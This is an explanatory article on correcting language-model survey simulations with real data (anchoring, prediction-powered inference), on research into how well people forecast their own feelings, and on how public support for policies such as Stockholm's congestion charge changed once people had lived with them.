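Most of the gain comes from the simple subtraction. In a related test, asking about the group and the whole population in separate prompts, rather than the same one, made the anchored estimates clearly less accurate.

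Anchoring keeps the differences between groups that the model predicts, so it cannot correct any that are exaggerated. The polls mostly covered American politics, where the differences between groups are well known. A model's training data probably contains less about how drivers and cyclists in a particular city disagree.

### Real answers in the prompt

The analyst can also put real results from other questions in the same survey into the prompt. On the weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents without these results, 38 with three of them, 45 with ten and about 50 with results from half the survey. Adding twelve other models instead gained only 1.5 respondents.

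Real answers help the model much more when they come from the same survey. On a slightly smaller set of questions, the model was worth 30 respondents when the prompt included no real answers, 31 when it included recent answers from other pollsters, 33 with answers from the previous week's poll and 54 with answers from the same survey. The gain was largest when the prompt included a question of the same type, such as another politician's favourability rating. Without one, the number of respondents the model was worth rose by only 28%.

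With a budget of 50 interviews per question, a council would do better to ask 50 people every question and add the simulator than to ask 100 people half of the questions and use their answers to predict the other half. Bang and colleagues calculate that the first design is worth 81 respondents per question and the second is worth 72. Putting real answers in the prompt is most useful when a finished survey left out a question.

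An earlier answer to the same question is better still. When the weekly polls repeated a question within about a month, the earlier result alone gave as much information as 286 respondents. If the council surveyed residents about the car-free centre last month and little has happened since, it should start from that result.

### Prediction-powered inference

All the methods so far let some of the simulator's error into the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older technique in survey statistics, measures that error on the question itself and removes it. The analyst simulates an answer for everyone in a large file of people, then surveys a small random sample and compares each person's real answer with the simulated one:

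corrected estimate = (average simulated answer in the large file) + (average of real minus simulated answers in the sample)

In symbols, with f(x) for the simulated answer of a person with characteristics x, and Y for a real answer:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(x_i))

The first sum covers the N people in the file and the second covers the n people in the survey. If the simulated answers are 7 points too high on average, the second term is about −7 and cancels the error. So the estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the model is.

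Suppose the council has a register of 50,000 residents with their ages, districts and household types. The model estimates each resident's probability of approving the plan, and the average is 62%. The council then surveys 400 residents picked at random, of whom 54% approve. The model's average estimate for the same 400 people is 61%. The correction is 54 − 61 = −7 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

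The survey alone would have given 54%. The corrected figure is a point higher because, judging by the simulated answers, the 400 residents happened to favour the plan slightly less than the city as a whole. The simulation only adjusts for this chance difference.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model distinguishes supporters from opponents. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

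Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

compared with Var(Y)/n for the survey alone. When N is large, the first term hardly matters. A constant error of 7 points doesn't matter either, because it shifts every difference Y − f by the same amount and leaves their variance unchanged.

In the example, Var(Y) is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If the simulated answers explain a tenth of the variation between residents (R² = 0.1) and are correctly scaled, Var(Y − f) is 0.9 × 0.2475 = 0.2228. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.36 points instead of 2.49, so the margin of error falls from 4.9 to 4.6 points. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that such an estimate is as precise as a survey of n/(1 − R²) people, which here is 444.

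### How large the gains are in practice

Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health, using a census file of more than three million people. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased the effective sample size by 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. The best language models increased it by less than 3% for either. The models had only demographic and economic facts about each person, which are weak predictors of most opinions.

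A language model may still be the better choice for a new question, because a conventional model needs earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5 mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers.

The two main methods suit surveys of different sizes. With one, a simulator worth 23 respondents adds the equivalent of 23 respondents on average to a survey of any size. The other, prediction-powered inference, increases the effective sample size by a percentage, so it adds more to larger surveys.

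| Real respondents | Plus a simulator worth 23 | Corrected, with a 2.8% gain | Corrected, with R² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 123 | 103 | 111 |
| 400 | 423 | 411 | 444 |
| 1,000 | 1,023 | 1,028 | 1,111 |

For a survey of 100 people, the simple weighted average looks better, but it includes part of the simulator's error on the question being asked. Prediction-powered inference gives an ordinary margin of error for that question, so it is safer when a council has one important decision to make.

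Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the survey alone, since subtracting an unrelated number from each answer adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ, which they calculate from the data:

θ̂ = (average real answer) + λ × (average simulated answer in the file − average simulated answer in the sample)

In the council's example, the estimate is 54 + λ × (62 − 61). With λ = 0 it equals the survey result of 54%, and with λ = 1 it equals the earlier 55%. For a very large file, the best λ is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which is close to zero when the simulated answers are nearly uncorrelated with the real ones.

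*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weight λ matters. The researchers used small or older models to simulate answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Depending on the method, the simulations alone missed the true average by 35% to 86%. Correcting them with 100 real answers and the best λ reduced the error to about 5% or less. With λ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than estimates from the 100 real answers alone.

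However, the best λ averaged only between 0.05 and 0.3, so the estimates relied mostly on the 100 people's answers. The simulations increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, and usually by much less. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of moral dilemmas, in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. They ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure a model's bias reliably would be just as happy to use those answers alone. For many surveys they probably would, but a gain of a few per cent can be worth having when interviews are expensive and the simulation is cheap.

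### Conditions for a valid correction

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* explains that poor predictions make the result less precise but not invalid, provided the analyst produces the predictions independently of the human answers used for the correction. The council therefore can't fine-tune a model on its 400 residents and use the same 400 to measure the model's error, because the model would look more accurate on them than on everyone else. To do both, it should split the sample. With 1,000 real answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction.

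The survey and the register must also represent the same population. If opponents of the plan are less likely to answer the survey, the correction carries that bias into the final estimate. With only a few dozen real answers, the correction can be far off.

If the council has several questions, it can save money by interviewing more people on those the model predicts badly. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) derive a square-root rule for this. If two questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the one whose answers have four times as much variance left after the prediction should get twice as many interviews. The analyst can estimate this variance from past surveys before the new one begins.

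### A valid total made from wrong answers

The corrected figure of 55% is a valid estimate for the city, but the correction doesn't fix the 50,000 simulated answers behind it. It shows that they are 7 points too high on average, but not which residents the model got wrong, so the council can't use them to list likely opponents. The council also can't assume that the same correction applies to follow-up questions it puts to the simulated residents.

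Subgroups need their own corrections for the same reason. If the errors in two districts cancel out in the city's total, the average correction is zero and the estimates for both districts stay wrong. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to simulated diets and checked seven groups. The error fell in six but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

A separate correction for each group solves this only if the survey includes enough people from each group. If 40 of the 400 residents own a shop in the centre, the margin of error for shopkeepers is about 15 percentage points using their survey answers alone. Anchoring may give a more precise figure, but the council would then rely on the model to predict how shopkeepers differ from everyone else.

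### The experience gap after correction

Interviews, anchors and corrections all move the estimate towards the described verdict, so they reduce S − D but don't change the experience gap, D − L.

The formula for worth in respondents gives a sense of how much this can matter. Suppose the council removes all simulation error and knows that exactly 55% of residents approve of the policy's description. After two years, 70% will approve of the policy. As an estimate of that later result, the earlier one has a squared error of 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, and the variance of one resident's later answer is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If gaps of this size were typical of such policies, a perfect survey of what residents say beforehand would be worth 0.42/0.045, or about nine residents who had lived with the change.

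## How well people predict their own feelings

When residents read about a car-free centre and say whether they would like living with it, they are making an affective forecast, a prediction of how they will feel in a future situation. Wrong forecasts are one cause of the experience gap. Psychologists have tested such forecasts since the 1990s, mostly on events with known dates, such as elections, exams and football matches, so that they can question people before and after.

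### How researchers test a forecast

In a typical test, people predict how happy they will be at some point after an event, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. When that time comes, they report how happy they are on the same scale, and the researchers compare the two numbers.

Researchers can check absolute accuracy, which is how close the predicted level of a feeling comes to the reported level, or relative accuracy, which is whether higher predictions go with higher reports. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who usually rates their good mood at 50 out of 100, predicts 80 and then reports 60. The forecast is 20 points too high, but the person was right to expect to feel better than usual.

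The two kinds of accuracy can come apart completely, as in these invented forecasts by four residents:

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after the change | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Forecasts, version A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Forecasts, version B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |

In version A, the forecasts are 1.5 points too low on average but rank the residents in the right order. In version B, the average forecast is correct, but the ranking is reversed and a typical resident's forecast is off by 2 points.

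Most of the research concerns one absolute error, the impact bias, which is the tendency to predict stronger or longer-lasting feelings than those that follow. People tend to overestimate how far an event will move them from their usual happiness, compared with what they later report. They expect too much joy from good events and too much misery from bad ones, so the errors can cancel out in an average over both kinds.

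Wilson and Gilbert's 2003 review, *Affective Forecasting*, divides a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People can get some of these right and others wrong.

### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

*Immune Neglect* by Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reports three of the best-known tests. In the first, students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and students who had recently been through one reported how happy they were. In the second, assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. Former assistant professors, whose tenure had been decided up to ten years earlier, reported how happy they were. In the third, voters leaving a polling station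 in the 1994 election for governor of Texas predicted how happy they would be if their candidate won and if their candidate lost, and the researchers phoned them a month later to ask how happy they were.

| Event | Predicted happiness (1 to 7) | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, after about two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, after about six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| No tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
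| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Own candidate lost, after a month | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won, after a month | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People expected setbacks to hurt much more than they did, while most of their forecasts for good events were close. The assistant professors expected a gap of about 2.5 points between success and failure in the first five years, but the reported gap was about half a point.

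The most important groups are small. Only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, and the election study reached only 25 of its 57 voters. The first two studies also compare some people's predictions with other people's reports. Those who dread a breakup most may cling to their partners, and those who dread being denied tenure may work hardest for it, so the people who went through these events may be the ones who minded them least. Some of the students with a recent breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters predicted and reported their feelings. Since the studies have different weaknesses but agree about setbacks, the direction of the prediction error is more trustworthy than its size.

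The voters also rated how good a governor George Bush would be, which is closer to judging a policy than rating their own happiness is. Supporters of his opponent gave him 2.93 out of 7 before the election and expected to give him the same if he won. A month after his victory they gave him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. Opponents of a car-free centre might similarly view it more favourably once the council approves it, before any streets close.

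### Focusing on one thing

When people imagine a future event, they tend to picture little else, even though ordinary life will soon take up most of their attention. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this explanation in *Focalism* with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia. About two months before a match, the fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win or a loss. Before predicting, some filled in a "diary" for a day after the match, estimating how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, studying and friends.

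Virginia won. Fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a 9-point scale, but the next day they were 0.14 points below it. Fans who had filled in the diary had expected to be 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below. The error was about 1.6 points without the diary and 0.6 with it, though with so few fans the difference could be due to chance.

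Wilson and colleagues also followed 263 fans at two universities through part of a season. On the Monday or Tuesday after a match, fans whose team had won were no happier than fans whose team had lost. When some of them listed what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the match.

The same mistake can affect judgements about whole ways of life. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others predicted the rating that a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests would give.

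After an adjustment for demographics, Californians' own ratings were only 0.01 points higher than Midwesterners', but Midwesterners had predicted a lead of 0.57 points and Californians 0.64. The students were right that Californians were more satisfied with their weather, by 4 points for winter. But the students also rated weather as less important to happiness than job prospects, money or social life. When they imagined life in the other region, the weather was the obvious difference, and they gave it too much weight.

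Schkade and Kahneman call this the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole while attending to one part, they give that part too much weight. The illusion was modest here, since the predicted lead was only about a third of a standard deviation. The study compared people who already lived in each region, so it doesn't show how anyone would feel after moving.

A survey can create the illusion by itself. Schkade and Kahneman describe an experiment in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. A one-page description of a car-free centre likewise makes residents think about traffic just before they say how much it matters to their lives.

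Schkade and Kahneman began this research to find out how well people predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations. Their results suggest that people who imagine a distant future may focus on what would seem strange about it and forget that the people living then will mostly be thinking about work, friends and meals.

### Overlooking coping and adaptation

Gilbert and colleagues attribute the gloomy forecasts partly to what they call immune neglect. When something bad happens, people find reasons why it wasn't so bad. They may decide that the partner was never right for them, or that the committee was biased. Because they do this without noticing, they leave it out of their forecasts.

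This explanation applies only to bad events, so it fits the finding that people mispredicted setbacks more than successes. Another possible explanation is that losing a job or a partner is a bigger event than gaining one, which leaves more room for exaggeration.

Gilbert and colleagues ran experiments that varied how easy a setback was to explain away. In one, students received an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer program's opinion is easier to dismiss. But in this and two similar experiments, people predicting their reactions expected to feel bad for equally long in both cases.

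People also adapt because new circumstances become familiar. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with the condition estimated 43% bad moods and 32% good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good.

Intense feelings may fade more quickly than mild ones, a tendency that Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists as the "region-beta paradox". One explanation is that people look for consoling reasons only when they are strongly distressed. If so, residents might get over losing their parking spaces sooner than they get over a daily irritation like delivery vans at dawn.

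### Projecting the present

People also overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones, an error the Happier Lives Institute lists as projection bias. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even though being hungry then didn't affect how hungry they would be in a week.

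The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this error with a simple formula in 2003:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

Here α measures the strength of the bias. When α is 0, people foresee their future tastes perfectly, and when it is 1, they assume their tastes will never change. Suppose a daily driver would rate a car-free centre 3 out of 10 with today's habits and 7 after getting used to the tram. With α = 0.5, the driver predicts a rating of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.

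Unlike the impact bias, projection doesn't always exaggerate the effect of an event. A resident who answers the survey after an hour in a traffic jam may expect to love the car-free centre, and one who has just carried heavy shopping home in the rain may expect to hate it. A council can reduce the influence of passing moods by surveying people over several weeks, but it can't reduce the influence of habits nearly all residents share this way.

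### Is the bias partly in the question?

Most of the tests described so far ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, the researchers ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that people misunderstand the first question. Having just imagined an election victory, they take it to mean how happy they will be about the victory, so their answer looks like a bad forecast of their general happiness, which they weren't predicting.

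Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half predicted their happiness about the result. Predictions for the two questions were almost identical: Obama's supporters gave 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9, and John McCain's supporters gave 3.01 and 3.06.

In the days after Obama's victory, the researchers again chose at random whether to ask students how happy they were in general or how happy they were about the result. Among students asked the general question, both Obama's and McCain's supporters had overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, McCain's by 1.44 standard deviations. Among those asked about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted their happiness almost exactly, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had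 predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

The 0.89 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the calculation pools Obama's and McCain's supporters, and anyone could predict that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory. The match between the average predicted and reported levels is better evidence.

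In another study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the choices, 75% or 81% said they had taken it to be about the election result. Another group of students predicted their general happiness after an exam grade. Some first answered separate questions about how happy they would be with the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students made milder predictions (7.4 instead of 8.4 out of 9 for a better grade than expected, and 5.1 instead of 4.3 for a worse one), which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

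Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). Much of their criticism concerned a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that Levine and colleagues had included in their article. Wilson and Gilbert argued that it left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, mixed conditions designed to have opposite effects, and recorded some results wrongly. Their corrections change the size of the bias considerably when people report their feelings about the event itself:

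| When people reported their feelings about the event | Bias according to Levine and colleagues | Bias according to Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| After a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |

These figures are in standard deviations, and each row covers only seven studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of the corrections. They also showed that the bias was still significantly larger for general questions asked after a delay, even when they adopted most of Wilson and Gilbert's choices. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people also exaggerate their feelings about the event itself, and by how much.

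Wilson and Gilbert offered another explanation for the misread question. People who expect an event to dominate their lives may focus on it, and so take a question about their general happiness to be about the event. The misreading would then result from focalism. Levine and colleagues answered that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, though they admitted that importance is only a rough measure of expected impact.

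Both sides could point to an experiment in which people read about a child's death. In the original version, by Gilbert and colleagues, readers who had just finished the article felt less bad than forecasters had predicted, but before rating their feelings they had answered a few questions about how well it was written. Levine and colleagues repeated the experiment with different delays. Forecasters predicted distress of 4.92 out of 9. Readers reported 4.33 immediately, 3.41 after the questions about the writing, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. Even the immediate rating was 0.59 points below the forecast, though that gap could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for making several comparisons.

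Other research suggests that people still exaggerate their future feelings somewhat even without a delay. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022) had students offer to share 100 yuan with a supposed partner, who accepted or rejected the offer. In the first experiment, students predicted happiness of 7.05 out of 9 if the partner accepted, but those whose offers were accepted reported 6.35 when they learned the result. Students predicted sadness of 6.29 after a rejection, but those whose offers were rejected reported 5.78. A second experiment with 192 students gave similar results.

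The randomised election study is strong evidence that the choice of question affects the size of the bias. People seem to predict fairly well how they will feel about an event when they think of it, but they overestimate how much it will affect their lives as a whole. Once residents have lived with a car-free centre, a council could ask them "How happy are you with the car-free centre?" or "How happy are you these days?" Their forecasts will probably be closer to their answers to the first question.

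The second question isn't necessarily the better one, because an outcome can matter greatly to people without changing their average mood. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people's everyday moods were about the same a few months before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the same people felt intense fear and anger when asked about the attacks. Their stable moods don't imply that preventing the attacks would have been pointless.

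### Who will feel better than whom

In 2012, Mathieu and Gosling combined earlier studies to measure relative accuracy, the correlation between predicted and experienced feelings. The average correlation was 0.28 across 16 studies, according to Levine and colleagues. Researchers often summarise the result by saying that forecasts are inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative ones.

That description is generous. A correlation of 0.28 means that forecasts account for about 8% of the variation in later feelings. If both follow a normal distribution, one can calculate how often the more optimistic of two randomly chosen people ends up happier:

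1/2 + arcsin(0.28)/π = 0.59

That is 59% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

A simulation adds its own error. Suppose a digital twin predicts a person's forecast with a correlation of 0.20, the average in Peng and colleagues' experiments, and the forecast predicts the person's later feelings with a correlation of 0.28. If the twin has no other information about those feelings, its answer correlates with them at 0.20 × 0.28, or about 0.06. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of questions, but it shows how poorly a twin might predict which residents will end up happy.

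### Forecasts in everyday life

Elections and breakups are rare, and people might predict their feelings better in familiar situations. Moeck and colleagues had 209 Australian adults predict their feelings for the coming week and, every evening, for the next day. Participants then reported how they felt through a phone app up to nine times a day. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

The forecasts for the next day were close on average, about 3 points too high for positive feelings and 6 points too high for negative ones, compared with the ratings people gave during the day. Forecasts for the week were worse for negative feelings. People predicted an average of 40, but their ratings averaged 24 in the moment and 32 when they looked back on the week. The forecasts were therefore 16 points too high compared with the ratings in the moment and 8 points too high compared with the ratings in hindsight.

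The relative results suggest that people know their usual mood much better than they know what will change it. People whose average forecast of good feeling for the week was 10 points higher than other people's felt about 8 or 9 points more on average. But on a day when someone forecast 10 points more than their own average, they felt only about 3 points more. Residents asked about a new policy have to make the harder kind of forecast, because they are predicting a departure from their ordinary lives.

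Oddly, people's forecasts for the week bore almost no relation to how they rated it afterwards, although the forecasts did predict their feelings in the moment. A programming error reduced the sample for the comparison with later ratings to 157 people, but that is still enough to detect a relation as strong as the others, so the result needs repeating.

In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, each morning 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how they had felt. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. In about a quarter of the evening surveys, people said the event had not gone at all as they expected. Some of the error in predicting feelings therefore comes from wrong expectations about the event itself.

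People can even underestimate how good they will feel about something pleasant. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people about a personal event four weeks away, such as buying a home or dining with a mother-in-law. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), they predicted 6.99 on average and reported 7.49 within hours of the event. They underestimated their satisfaction with both good and bad events, though more with bad ones. People knew these events were coming and had often experienced them before, which may explain why they didn't expect too much of the good ones.

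### Match Day

American medical students learn on a single day in March which hospital programme will train them for the next three to seven years. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) asked 178 of them beforehand how they would feel on an evening in the following week, then asked them that evening how they felt.

| Happiness about the match or during the day | Predicted | Reported |
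|---|---|---|
| How intense (1 to 9) | 7.64 | 7.53 |
| How frequent (1 to 9) | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| Share of the day in a happy mood | 69% | 62% |

The students predicted the intensity of their happiness well but overestimated how often they would feel happy about the match and how much of the day they would be in a happy mood. This fits the view that people know how they will feel when they think about an event but overestimate how much of their lives it will occupy. In a study of the 2020 presidential election, Carlson and colleagues also found that forecasts of intensity were the most accurate.

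Match Day is a poor test of forecasts about bad outcomes, because 95% of the students considered their result good and about half got their first choice. Students forecast their feelings less accurately the lower they had ranked the programme they got. In a survey about a disputed policy, the least accurate forecasts should therefore come from people who end up with an outcome they didn't want.

### When people don't adapt

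A forecast of lasting unhappiness is wrong only if the unhappiness fades. In a famous 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, people paralysed in accidents rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 in the comparison group. Schkade and Kahneman mention the study as showing only small differences in life satisfaction between people with paraplegia and others, but the difference was larger than that description suggests.

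Studies that follow the same people for years give better evidence, because they include ratings from before the event. In 2004, Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener analysed 15 years of surveys of more than 24,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered. On average it stayed below its earlier level even after they found new work.

Lucas found still less recovery from long-term disability in a 2007 study of German and British surveys. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, with the largest falls among the most severely disabled, and it rose little afterward. This is compatible with the students' reports about their paraplegic friends, because someone can be in a good mood most of the time and still be less satisfied with life than before the accident.

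Even the California study shows limits to adaptation. Midwestern students had lived with cold winters but were still much less satisfied with their winters than Californians were with theirs. But the cold had little effect on how Midwesterners judged their lives as a whole.

A council therefore shouldn't discount every gloomy forecast by the same amount. A driver who expects to be miserable without a parking space may well be overlooking how quickly new routines form, but a shopkeeper who expects to lose the business and be unhappy about it for years may be right.

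## What people say before and after living with an outcome

Laboratory studies test whether people can predict their feelings, but a council mostly wants to know whether residents will approve of a policy. For some real policies, researchers asked the public the same question before and after the policy began, which directly measures the experience gap, D − L. One of the best-documented cases is a charge for driving into central Stockholm, which resembles the car-free centre.

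### The Stockholm congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers one to two euros each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday. Most residents were against it. Before the 2002 election the mayor had promised not to introduce a charge, but the mayor's party then agreed to a trial in return for the Green Party's support in national government. The trial lasted seven months and cut traffic across the boundary by about 22%. The charge then stopped. Residents voted in September on whether to bring it back, and it returned permanently in 2007.

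Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, after the decision to hold a trial | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
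| December 2007, after the charge returned | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

In the referendum, 53% voted for the congestion charge. By 2013, support in the city had passed 70%, according to *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017).

The size of the experience gap depends on the dates. It is −19 points (34 − 53) from the 2005 survey to April 2006, and −34 from 2005 to 2011. Each gap is 9 points smaller if measured from 2004, because support fell during a year of fierce debate before anyone had paid anything. A simulation that matched the 2005 survey perfectly would have predicted a heavy defeat in the referendum. The last poll during the trial found 54% support, which ACCESS Magazine (2016) calls a good predictor of the result.

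The later rise in the last column of the table came more from a fall in "no" answers than from growth in "yes" answers. Between April 2006 and December 2007, "yes" grew by only 4 points, while "no" fell by 15 and "don't know" more than doubled. Each survey questioned different people, so we can't trace individuals, but it looks as if many opponents lost interest instead of becoming supporters. The 2007 survey also covered only the city, where support was usually about 3 points higher than in the surrounding county, but that difference is too small to explain the change.

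### Why opinion changed

The obvious explanation is that the charge worked better than people had feared. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, questioned people before and after the trial. Afterwards, people believed the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more, and cost them less, than they had expected. According to *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, the University of Aberdeen's summary of the study, 62% of participants said congestion had fallen more than they expected, and 48% said they had overestimated the cost.

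Eliasson doubts that this was the main reason. People who thought the charge reduced congestion were always more likely to support it, but the number who thought so rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support also rose within every group, whatever its members believed. Among people who thought the charge had some benefits, it went from 35% at its lowest to 77%, and among those who thought the charge had no effect, it more than tripled. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, because support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid the charge, and people without a car changed their minds too.

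Another possibility is that people misjudged how much they would have to change their own lives. Eliasson estimates that their answers about how they had changed their driving imply a 5% to 10% fall in car trips, but private trips across the boundary actually fell by about 30%. People hadn't noticed around three quarters of the change they had made. A standard transport model, which predicts trips from their time and cost, was much more accurate, forecasting a 16% fall in total traffic during charging hours when the actual fall was 20%. If drivers adapted without noticing, it makes sense that they had feared a disruption they never experienced. But this can't explain why people who never drove into the city also became more positive.

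People also forgot what they used to think. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When asked in 2007 about the same period, only 13% said so, although the share of "yes" voters had risen by about 19 points. An analyst who has no record of the described verdict therefore can't reconstruct it by asking people later what they thought at the time.

To measure any such change in opinion in Gothenburg, researchers surveyed residents in November 2012, shortly before a similar congestion charge began, and again a year later. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) reports that support rose from 33% to 50%, while people's views on taxes, inequality and the environment hardly changed. Hess and Börjesson conclude that people tend to support whatever arrangement is already in place. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion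 pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) agree that this status quo bias was the main cause in Gothenburg, and attribute none of the change to the benefits being greater than people expected.

Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could produce such a bias. Before the charge, a driver may think saving ten minutes isn't worth two euros. Once used to the faster trip, the same driver may prefer to pay the two euros rather than lose those ten minutes.

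Still, "status quo bias" is partly a name for whatever remains after researchers have ruled out the causes they can measure. In an article from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, Börjesson says none of the explanations the team tried could account for the change. Status quo bias also doesn't easily explain the Stockholm referendum. Residents voted more than a month after the trial ended, when driving into the city was free again, and a majority still chose the charge. A preference for the current arrangement should have favored voting against the charge, unless the seven-month trial had already made it feel normal.

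Eliasson favours a political explanation. During the debate, the charge stood for a broken promise and, to some drivers, an attack on cars in general. After the referendum it had democratic backing, the new centre-right majority adopted it, and the government set the revenue aside for a motorway. People could now judge it as dull traffic management. This would explain why support before the trial fell most among people who didn't expect to pay, and why so many later lost interest. But it is an interpretation after the fact, and Eliasson admits that no single explanation is conclusive. The improvement in traffic probably helped at first, but it can't explain why support for the charge kept growing after people had stopped noticing the improvement.

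### Support can also fall

As in Stockholm, support for smoking bans often rises after they take effect. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004, and Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed Irish smokers before the law and again several months after it began. Their support for a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%.

The United States had the opposite experience when it began keeping clocks on summer time all year in January 1974 to save energy, which made winter mornings darker and evenings lighter. According to a Washington Post article quoted by Daring Fireball (2021), the polling company Roper found 73% support in late 1973 and 30% in February and March. Kennedy, on the History website, reports a fall from 79% to 42% in a University of Chicago survey. Congress ended the experiment that autumn. According to National Geographic, senators acknowledged that it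 had saved about 100,000 barrels of oil a day but decided that the public's dislike of dark mornings mattered more.

| Policy | Support before | Support after | Experience gap (D − L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm charge, 2005 to April 2006 | 34% | 53% | −19 |
| Gothenburg charge, 2012 to 2013 | 33% | 50% | −17 |
| Irish pub smoking ban, smokers only | 13% | 46% | −33 |
| US year-round summer time, Roper | 73% | 30% | +43 |
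| US year-round summer time, University of Chicago | 79% | 42% | +37 |

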